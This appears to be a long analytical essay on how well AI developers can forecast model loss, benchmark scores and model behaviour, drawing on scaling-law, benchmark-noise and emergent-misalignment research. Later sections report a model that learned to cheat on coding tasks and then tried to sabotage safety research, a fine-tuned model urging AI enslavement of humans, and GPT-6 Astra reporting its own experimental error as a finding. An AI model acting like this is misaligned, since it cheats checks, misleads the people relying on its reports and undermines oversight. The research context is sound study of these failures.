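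In spring 2026 Marin tried a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. Percy Liang, who started Marin with David Hall, publicly announced a forecast loss of 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). Hall reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) that the result was within 1% of the forecast, and Surya Dantuluri, who republished Liang's post, wrote that the run beat it. The final loss was thus between about 2.23 and 2.25.

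A third model, Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, also finished within 1% of its target, according to Dial. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast of the 535-billion-parameter model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts many kinds of text. In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching Marin's predictions. The schedule was less predictable. Marin expected to finish on December 1 but finished on November 5.

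These errors are far smaller than those of a simple guess. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Someone who had seen only a run with one three-hundredth of the computation, and guessed that the loss would stay the same, would have predicted 2.74. This 29% error is more than a hundred times as large as Delphi's.

However, a 1% error is large when choosing between designs. At this size, lowering loss by 1% takes nearly 40% more computation, and lowering it by 0.2% takes about 7% more. If one design is 10% more efficient than another, a developer can't use a forecast that may be off by 1% to choose between them.

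### Two laws that disagreed

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from their scaling experiments that developers with more computation should use most of the increase to make their models bigger. Their law implied that a developer with ten times the computation should train a model with about 5.5 times as many parameters on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

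Lourie and colleagues note that the first law led developers to train early language models on too little text. Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about as much compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

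Both teams had plenty of quick, clear feedback. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in method: whether researchers counted the computation in the model's last layer, how gradually they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they adjusted their settings to the size of the model. These details matter most in small models, so a choice that seemed harmless could change the slope of the whole curve.

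Large runs did not quickly expose the mistake, for much the same reason that Hogarth's hiring manager never learns how the applicants he rejects would have performed. Developers who built models in Kaplan's proportions saw only the loss of those models. They did not train smaller models on more text, which would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. They could not have learned this from a smooth, falling loss curve, or even from a perfect forecast of Gopher's loss.

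### How much tuning a small model needs

Before each run, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. To fit a scaling law, they need the lowest loss that each size of model can reach, but they know only the lowest loss from the settings they have tried.

Lourie and colleagues measured how the number of combinations of settings tried at each model size affects scaling laws. They fitted the laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the law was too noisy to estimate reliably, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated badly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

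Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four tries, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 28% for the small model and 73% for the larger one. Too little tuning usually raises the small model's loss more than the larger one's, so the fitted curve tends to be too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

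Even an exact loss measurement can be inaccurate feedback if the model was badly tuned, because the researcher needs to know what loss a well-tuned model would have reached. More practice on small models can fix this, since 256 runs at 4 million parameters together use less than half a percent of the compute of one run at a billion.

Uneven tuning has also exaggerated the benefits of new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Several inventors claimed that their optimizers reached a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned and compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimizers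 could also change late in a run, so anyone who compared them halfway through might have picked the wrong one.

Small experiments can also make an idea look weaker than it is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little, or even do harm, in small runs but become more valuable as computation grows. A researcher who tests such an idea only on small models will probably discard it and never learn that it would have worked in a large run.

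### Curves that agree only near the data

Even with good tuning, a scaling law can become unreliable when extended far beyond its data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss *E* varied widely. *E* is hard to estimate from small models because large penalties are added to it, but it makes up nearly all the loss in a big enough model.

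This can change which design seems better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalization layers, the parts of a model that keep its internal numbers in a manageable range. When they let each design have its own *E*, the one that did worse in their experiments appeared to overtake the other at sizes they had not tested. When they assumed both designs had the same *E*, it never did. They had to judge how far to trust the curve, and they preferred the design that was better at sizes close to those they had tested and easier to tune.

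The Chinchilla formula has the same weakness. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of its data from a published plot and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.82 instead of 1.69, and different values for the other terms. At 20 tokens per parameter, both versions give a loss of 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters, but for one with a trillion, the original gives 1.80 and the new one 1.88, a gap of about 4%.

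Another problem arises when researchers always use the same ratio of text to parameters. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why. If every run has *D* = *kN*, and α and β are equal, the formula becomes

*L* = *E* + (*A* + *B*/*k*^α)/*N*^α

The runs then determine the sum in parentheses but not *A* and *B* separately. For example, with 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.3, *A* = 400 and *B* = 400 fit as well as *A* = 200 and *B* = 891. But for a model with a billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair gives a loss of *E* + 0.96 and the second gives *E* + 0.76. Real exponents differ slightly, so the data contain some information about the split, but often very little.

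Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published sets of experiments and found that 13 did not vary the ratio of text to model size enough to pass their test. Most of the failures were mild, and a scaling law fitted at one ratio can still forecast well at that ratio. In their own experiments, with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, laws fitted to runs that varied size and text more freely predicted new runs better in 97.3% of comparisons.

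A forecast's uncertainty range can also be too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true loss 95 times out of 100, but researchers usually calculate it from the scatter of the small runs around the curve. That scatter does not show whether the curve bends later or whether poor tuning shifted all the points. If errors are normally distributed and the real uncertainty is twice what the researchers assumed, a 95% interval will contain the true loss only about 67% of the time. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla paper's intervals were far too narrow for the number of runs behind them.

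### Marin 32B

Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model shows that trials at other sizes can mislead, even when one of them is larger. Marin had trained an 8-billion-parameter model without trouble, and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had also been stable. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Hall says the team "yolo'd the hypers and kicked off the run," reusing most of the 8-billion-parameter model's recipe.

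The loss soon began to spike and then recover. Marin was training in public, so it got a lot of advice. The Marin team recalls that some people said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team's own experience suggested that spikes were harmless if the model recovered quickly. Everyone was looking at the same curve, which updated every few seconds, but few of them could have seen many runs of this kind through to the end.

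Marin first limited how far the model could change in one step, then skipped suspicious steps. These measures softened the spikes but did not stop them. After about 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal records from an earlier point in the run, which helped for a few thousand steps. It also tried a different optimizer, but the loss eventually began to climb.

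QK-norm, a change to the model's attention mechanism, eliminated the spikes. Attention determines which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction, and QK-norm rescales the numbers that attention compares so they can't grow too large. The loss rose after the change but then recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

The Marin team had considered QK-norm before the run but left it out, which they later blamed on "some hubris from our 8B experience." This is the kind of carried-over confidence that Kahneman and Klein describe. But the team also points out that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without QK-norm, so different settings might also have worked.

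### Few outcomes at full size

A researcher can train thousands of small models, but hardly anyone can repeat a run that takes months. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 25 billion parameters takes as much compute as 41 million runs with 4 million parameters. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) describes how opportunities for direct experiments disappear at the largest scales. Researchers therefore get much less frequent feedback about loss in the largest models, where forecasts matter most, than in small ones.

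Hall writes that Marin's scaling laws let it know "almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before a run starts. Delphi, the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball support him, but they are only three results. Even if each forecast independently had a 63% chance of missing by more than 1%, all three would succeed about 5% of the time. The small runs suggest the true risk is much lower, provided the large run behaves like them, but Marin 32B did not behave like the runs on either side of it.

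The hundreds of thousands of steps within a large run can't make up for this shortage, because they all share one design, one dataset and one history, so they aren't independent tests of a forecast. They are better for catching faults. *Scaling with Collapse* shows that, with suitable settings, the loss curves of models of different sizes coincide after rescaling. A large run that departs from the shared curve probably has a fault, which its developers can fix before the loss looks obviously wrong.

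Fitted curves produced the forecasts for GPT-4 and Marin's models. Their success is evidence that loss follows a regular pattern, but it doesn't show how well an experienced researcher could guess the final loss without a curve. People still have to decide which recipe to use, which runs to include in the fit and when to stop trusting the result.

Researchers also need judgment to catch failures that the formula leaves out. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial was most worried about problems nobody had thought of, so he used the hardware as heavily as possible for a month and looked through many plots by hand. In about one run out of ten, one fault made an important set of parameters collapse about once in 10,000 steps. A few short trials would probably have missed it. Another setting looked fine until the team raised the learning rate by a fifth, when growing spikes appeared in the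 signals that guide training. This kind of skill is much harder to score than a forecast of loss, because a fault that everyone has missed leaves no record until a run goes wrong.

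## Benchmark scores: plentiful but noisy feedback on capabilities

Benchmark results are plentiful. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) released 900,000 of them from hundreds of open models, and anyone can add more by running a public test. But a developer who has forecast a model's loss to within 1% still doesn't know how the model will do on a math exam, because several steps lie between the loss and the score. Some add random noise, and others change how the score responds to the loss.

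### From loss to a score

Because loss is an average, one of two models with equal loss may be slightly better at predicting recipes and the other at predicting chemistry. They will then assign different probabilities to the right answer on a chemistry test.

A scoring rule then turns those probabilities into points. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the model gets a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Suppose more training raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30%, and that of the most probable wrong option from 25% to 35%. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the model still gets no point.

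Tests that require an exact answer can bend the curve even more sharply. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with independent probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the score from 3% to 11%, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.97 raises the score from 35% to 74%. This effect adds no randomness, and a forecaster who knows the scoring rule can allow for it, but it magnifies errors in the forecast of *p*. Near *p* = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in *p* puts the predicted score off by about 4 points.

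In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that scoring rules explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers had reported. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points out that other jumps remain even under a more lenient scoring rule.

The score also depends on how testers word the question, how many options they offer, how many attempts they allow, and whether the model may reason or use tools before it answers. Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, on worked examples, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. A forecast based on pretraining runs leaves this stage out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about forecasting scores, but they warn in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that further training can change accuracy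 and may need a different formula.

### How much scores vary by chance

Repeated runs of the same experiment give different results, so even a perfect predictor would make some errors, called the noise floor. Researchers can measure it by repeating an experiment with a new random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training or testing.

The error bar people usually quote for a benchmark score covers only chance in the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and some of the starting values. The team asked the same 1,000 questions each time and had the model always give its most probable answer, so any difference in scores had to come from training. Scores varied roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points that a test of this size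 implies. The team wrote that it had been reporting differences too small for its test to resolve.

Scores also vary within a single pretraining run. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints, or saved copies, of models with a billion parameters. They then trained 20 more models of this size, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the checkpoints of one run. A developer can therefore estimate a benchmark's noise from one run without training ten models.

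Some of the error in forecasts comes from this noise. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would score on 30 tasks, the correlation between a task's noise and its forecast error was 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks. Much of the rest may come from formulas with the wrong shape. On four tasks, including MMLU, the forecasts were off by a similar 2% to 3%, even though some of these tasks were much noisier than others. This makes noise a poor explanation for the errors on the less noisy tasks.

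Reasoning models add more noise because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when researchers tested nine models 20 times each. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 competition math problems, each worth 3.3 points. Independent luck on each problem can't explain the top of that range, because it would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, on 30 problems. Either something shifted many answers in a run together, or the larger figures are the full spread of scores rather than standard deviations.

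Averaging repeated attempts quickly reduces this noise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gave one model eight attempts at each AIME problem, averaged the results, and did this 16 times. The average score was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With one attempt per problem, the standard deviation would have been about 2.0 × √8, or 5.7 points, close to the bottom of the range in *A Sober Look*. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations below 5 points for AIME over eight repeats, below 2 for GPQA (a set of hard science questions), and below 0.5 for its other benchmarks.

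Some benchmarks give even steadier scores. *DERELAB* (2026), which introduces a reasoning test that generates its questions automatically, tested eight models on 20 fresh sets of questions. About 95% of the variation in accuracy came from consistent differences between models and test conditions, and only about 5% came from which set of questions the models got. The 95% figure is high partly because the models and conditions differed so much, so it doesn't guarantee that the test could separate two models of nearly equal ability.

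A noisy test can still be useful if the models' scores differ enough. Heineman and colleagues checked how often small models' scores ranked training datasets in the same order as larger models' scores did. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise predicted this agreement well, while neither did alone. Using more questions or attempts can improve that ratio, but it doesn't remove the noise from training.

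### When scores follow a curve

Researchers disagree about whether scores are regular enough to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues went back to results that Samir Gadre and others had collected in 2024 on 46 tasks, and checked how well each task fitted the formula

*y* = *a* · exp(*c* · *x*) + *b*

where *y* is the score, *x* is the loss on a held-out text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted values. Plotted against the exponential term, the scores should fall on a straight line. They did so closely in only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. In the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, jumped around, or had no trend at all.

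Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got a much more encouraging result. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. When every model had 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a simple law described the scores:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

Here *C* is the compute used in training, *A* and α are fitted separately for each benchmark, and *Q* is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.2, a model that starts at 5% would rise to about 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

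To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to their smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With α = 0.2, the law implies that 6.7 times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 62%, so guessing no change would be 12 points off. The formula is clearly useful, but these predictions extrapolate less far than Marin's 300-fold extrapolation of loss, and their errors are larger relative to those of a simple guess.

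They also tried forecasting in two stages, first predicting loss on the benchmark's answers from compute, then predicting accuracy from that loss. The relative errors were about three times as large as with the direct law, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things on different data. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a curve had a particular shape, and a task can fail that test even if a forecast for the next model would be only a few points off. Krajewski and colleagues measured forecast errors, but on benchmarks where their models were already making progress. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, and they say extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs by task. Someone who has only seen models score at chance, as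 the early GPT-3 models did on three-digit addition, can't use the law yet because those models are below the threshold.

The abilities that a given amount of compute produces also depend on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mix of data fixed within each set of experiments. They trained most of their models on web text, code and math, and a set of others on C4, a collection of web pages. The law still worked for the C4 models on general questions, but their scores on code and math fell to about chance.

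Several teams have found that models with equal loss tend to have equal benchmark scores, even if one is large and trained briefly while the other is small and trained for longer. When models are trained on the same data, the loss is a good summary of how much they have learned from it. Models trained on different data may have learned different things, and their losses may not be comparable.

Lourie and colleagues give an example from CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores sooner, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the text used to measure loss changed.

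Small differences in the test can matter too. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices and models built differently. Scores on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too close together. Lourie and colleagues found the trend when they looked at models with a wider range of losses. A forecaster who had seen only the narrower range might have wrongly concluded that BoolQ scores follow no regular pattern, when there was just too little data to show it.

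Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves sizable errors in predicted benchmark scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a standard formula to predict models' scores on 66 tasks from their true future loss, and the predictions were off by 3.56 points on average. They also trained a small neural network on 9,504 curves of how scores changed during earlier training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, including the probability of each token in a sample text, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points. The standard formula's errors were about four times as large on kinds of models unlike those in the data as on familiar ones.

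The network resembles a very experienced expert in that it learned from thousands of past cases instead of starting from a rule. Its success means that benchmark scores contain regularities that the usual formulas miss. In lens model terms, *Re* was low partly because researchers had used too few cues. But the network was given the start of each run and its scores so far, which aren't available to someone forecasting a model before its training begins.

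### One model, several scores

A benchmark score can have little noise and still measure the wrong thing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

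ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a grid of colored squares and a list of legal moves, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, scores a model on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

The setup decides what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI noticed this when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at the games despite having solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the official setup, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record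 instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote only a sixth as much, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*, 2026).

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by having the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4%. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result.

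| Model | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, record compressed | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Model writes the rules as a program | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
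| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

Each group of rows shows the same model. The right score depends on the question. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies because it lets every model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup comes closer to what a customer could get from the model with good software around it.

The setup also changes how much other settings matter. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard score rises from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the adapted score stays between 98.4% and 99.9%. A forecast of "about 60%" would have been nearly right or badly wrong depending on the setup and reasoning effort, which few people would think to specify in advance.

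### Test scores and real work

People often look at benchmark scores to find out whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results from November 2026. Graders marked the models' output by hand, using the standard Epoch applies to its employees. No model met the full standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

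There was no such gap in October, when the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The November results showed that models with similar index scores don't always do similar work, which October's results alone would not have shown.

These figures are also somewhat noisy. The October test had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If November's test was about as large, and the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A difference of 17 points would then probably be real, but its size would be quite uncertain.

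Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. Real work also requires judgment that benchmarks rarely require. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

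The average score on a hand-graded test of real work will understate progress if researchers keep removing the tasks that models master. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. The average also doesn't measure how much of the job is automated, since an employee's work that met 65% of the criteria would go back for revision.

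In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks designed to measure economic value. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four. If an answer key is wrong, correct answers can be marked as errors, and a better model may score lower as a result.

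### How forecasts of scores turned out

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in much the same way as its loss. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' results and extrapolated from runs with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average result followed the curve well, though individual problems did not always get easier for larger models.

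Participants in forecasting contests usually predict the best score that any model will have reached by a certain date. This is harder because the score depends on how much companies spend, what new methods they find and when they release their models. So errors in these contests aren't directly comparable with the 1% errors for loss, where the forecasters knew the model's size, data and training method.

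In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. MATH, a set of competition math problems, had come out only in 2021, so forecasters had almost no past results to go on. The best score was then about 7%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts were also slightly too low for a video test, but too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist tampering.

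The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and 80 subject experts. In 2025 the institute looked back at questions on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had expected slower progress. On average, the superforecasters had given what happened a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For a gold medal by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

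The experts may have done better because they knew useful cues, or they may have generally expected AI to advance quickly and happened to be forecasting in years when it did. Four questions are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the same wave of better models settled all four. The superforecasters had a long record of good feedback, but mostly on other subjects.

### Benchmarks that last less than a year

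When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%. It rose to 7.8% by July, and in early September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Extrapolating linearly from the March and July scores would have predicted about 12% for September, and extrapolating exponentially would have predicted less than 50%. When scores rise this fast, a forecaster whose only mistake is being two months off on timing can miss the score by 55 points.

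A forecaster had only a few chances to learn from ARC-AGI-3 before models reached the top of it. Models are reaching the top of other benchmarks too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. After that, a forecaster can't see further improvement from the scores, just as a shop manager who has sold out can't see further demand from sales. The step from 99.9% to 100% on the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup gives almost no information about how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than its predecessor. On the standard setup, where scores can still rise, the improvement was 7.6 points.

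Forecasters can learn lessons from one benchmark that apply to the next: scores often follow an S-shaped curve, forecasters should ask about the setup before giving a number, and their forecasts have tended to be too low. It may also help to forecast when a model will pass a given score, rather than the score on a given date, because a small error in timing can mean a large error in score where the curve is steep. But designers choose tasks that current models fail, not a random sample of what AI might do, so a low first score mainly reflects that choice and is weak evidence of how long the benchmark will stay difficult.

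Epoch's index offers a longer record because it puts many benchmarks on one scale and can add new ones as old ones saturate. Forecasters who predict the index can therefore keep learning from their mistakes for years. But the index rated Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly equal when their scores on work for Epoch were 17 points apart.

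## Model behavior: rare feedback that depends on context

A developer can test how well a model does math right away by giving it thousands of problems. To find out whether the model deceives people, the developer has to wait for it to do so or build a situation in which it might. Some failures, such as flattering users, are common enough to count easily, but serious ones are usually too rare.

People who work with a model every day can miss some of its tendencies. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, an AI researcher, describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure what a model without safeguards can do. Anthropic wanted the models only to be obedient, but they also had some malicious tendencies of their own, and the staff who used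 them while developing newer models had not realized it.

Sparse feedback slows learning, but in Hogarth's later scheme an environment is wicked only if its feedback is unrepresentative. Feedback on model behavior can be both sparse and unrepresentative, and research on emergent misalignment helps to separate the two problems.

### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe accidentally making a model misaligned. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

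The model learned to do the same. It wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, while the original GPT-4o rarely did. It also changed in ways unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or suggested violence to people with everyday problems. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The same training on the newer GPT-4.1 produced a rate of about 50%.

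Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. In the original tests, neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to reveal. According to Evans, Anthropic later got a similar effect in a more realistic setting. It let a model learn to cheat on some of its coding tasks during training, and the model later tried to sabotage safety research it was supposed to be helping with.

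The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions afterward because they brought out interesting behavior. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still far too high for a product.

The effect also varies between models, and between repeated runs with the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds. Two models became misaligned both times and three only once. One of those three was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. On a ten-point alignment scale, it scored 0.99 points worse than a version trained on secure code in the first run and 2.06 points worse in the second. Only the second difference was statistically significant, so a single run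 could have led a researcher to either conclusion.

Some of this variation follows a pattern. Larger models were more susceptible (size and effect strength had a correlation of 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected consistently. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had originally learned well than from tasks it had learned badly, although the comparison covers only six tasks. An expert could learn cues like these, but researchers could only look for them once they knew the effect existed.

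Researchers don't yet agree on all the cues. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and that in five of seven cases a developer could stop training in between and keep at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had followed a different model through training and concluded that stopping early was not a simple way to avoid misalignment.

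### What researchers expected

Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to their article that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behavior. Evans, who supervised the project, says that they ran "a little survey" in which they asked people to predict the result without revealing it, and that these people did not expect it.

Evans doesn't say how many people took part in the survey or how the team worded the questions, and both matter. Someone who gave the result a 5% chance and someone who gave it a 0.01% chance would both say they did not expect it. The first might be a good forecaster who saw an unlikely thing happen, while the second was almost certainly wrong about how models learn. The 2022 tournament on benchmark scores recorded probabilities, so we can tell how wrong those forecasters were. The survey, as Evans describes it, shows only whether people expected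 the result.

*Nature* published the referees' reports on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and the referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another did not, because earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training might switch off refusal everywhere. The team replied that refusal was a separate issue, because their models gave malicious answers to harmless questions and behaved quite differently from models trained to stop refusing. The second referee also already knew the result, so their explanation is weak evidence that they could have predicted it.

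Emergent misalignment shows that experts can miss a large effect, but even a large, carefully worded survey about it could not measure how often they do, because the result became famous for being surprising. Suppose researchers run 1,000 fine-tuning experiments and experts would correctly predict 950 of them. The other 50 will attract the most attention, and experts surveyed about any of those will be wrong.

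There is also a bias in the other direction, since surprises that nobody discovers never count against the experts. *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley's account of the discovery, attributes much of it to luck. He was studying whether a model trained to write insecure code could tell that it was doing so. While trying out the model, he happened to ask how well it was aligned with human values, and its low rating of itself surprised him. A colleague suggested checking whether the rating was accurate, and they eventually got a clearly misaligned answer when they asked the model for three thoughts about humans and AIs.

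In its final wording, that question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone would have to ask it 14 times to have a better than even chance of seeing one. Betley also notes that the effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so the team would probably have missed it with the smaller set.

A fair test would resemble Marin's forecasts of loss. Before running any experiments, researchers would list a few dozen fine-tuning experiments and ask experts for the probabilities of different outcomes. They would then publish every result, including the dull ones.

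### Who decides what counts as misaligned

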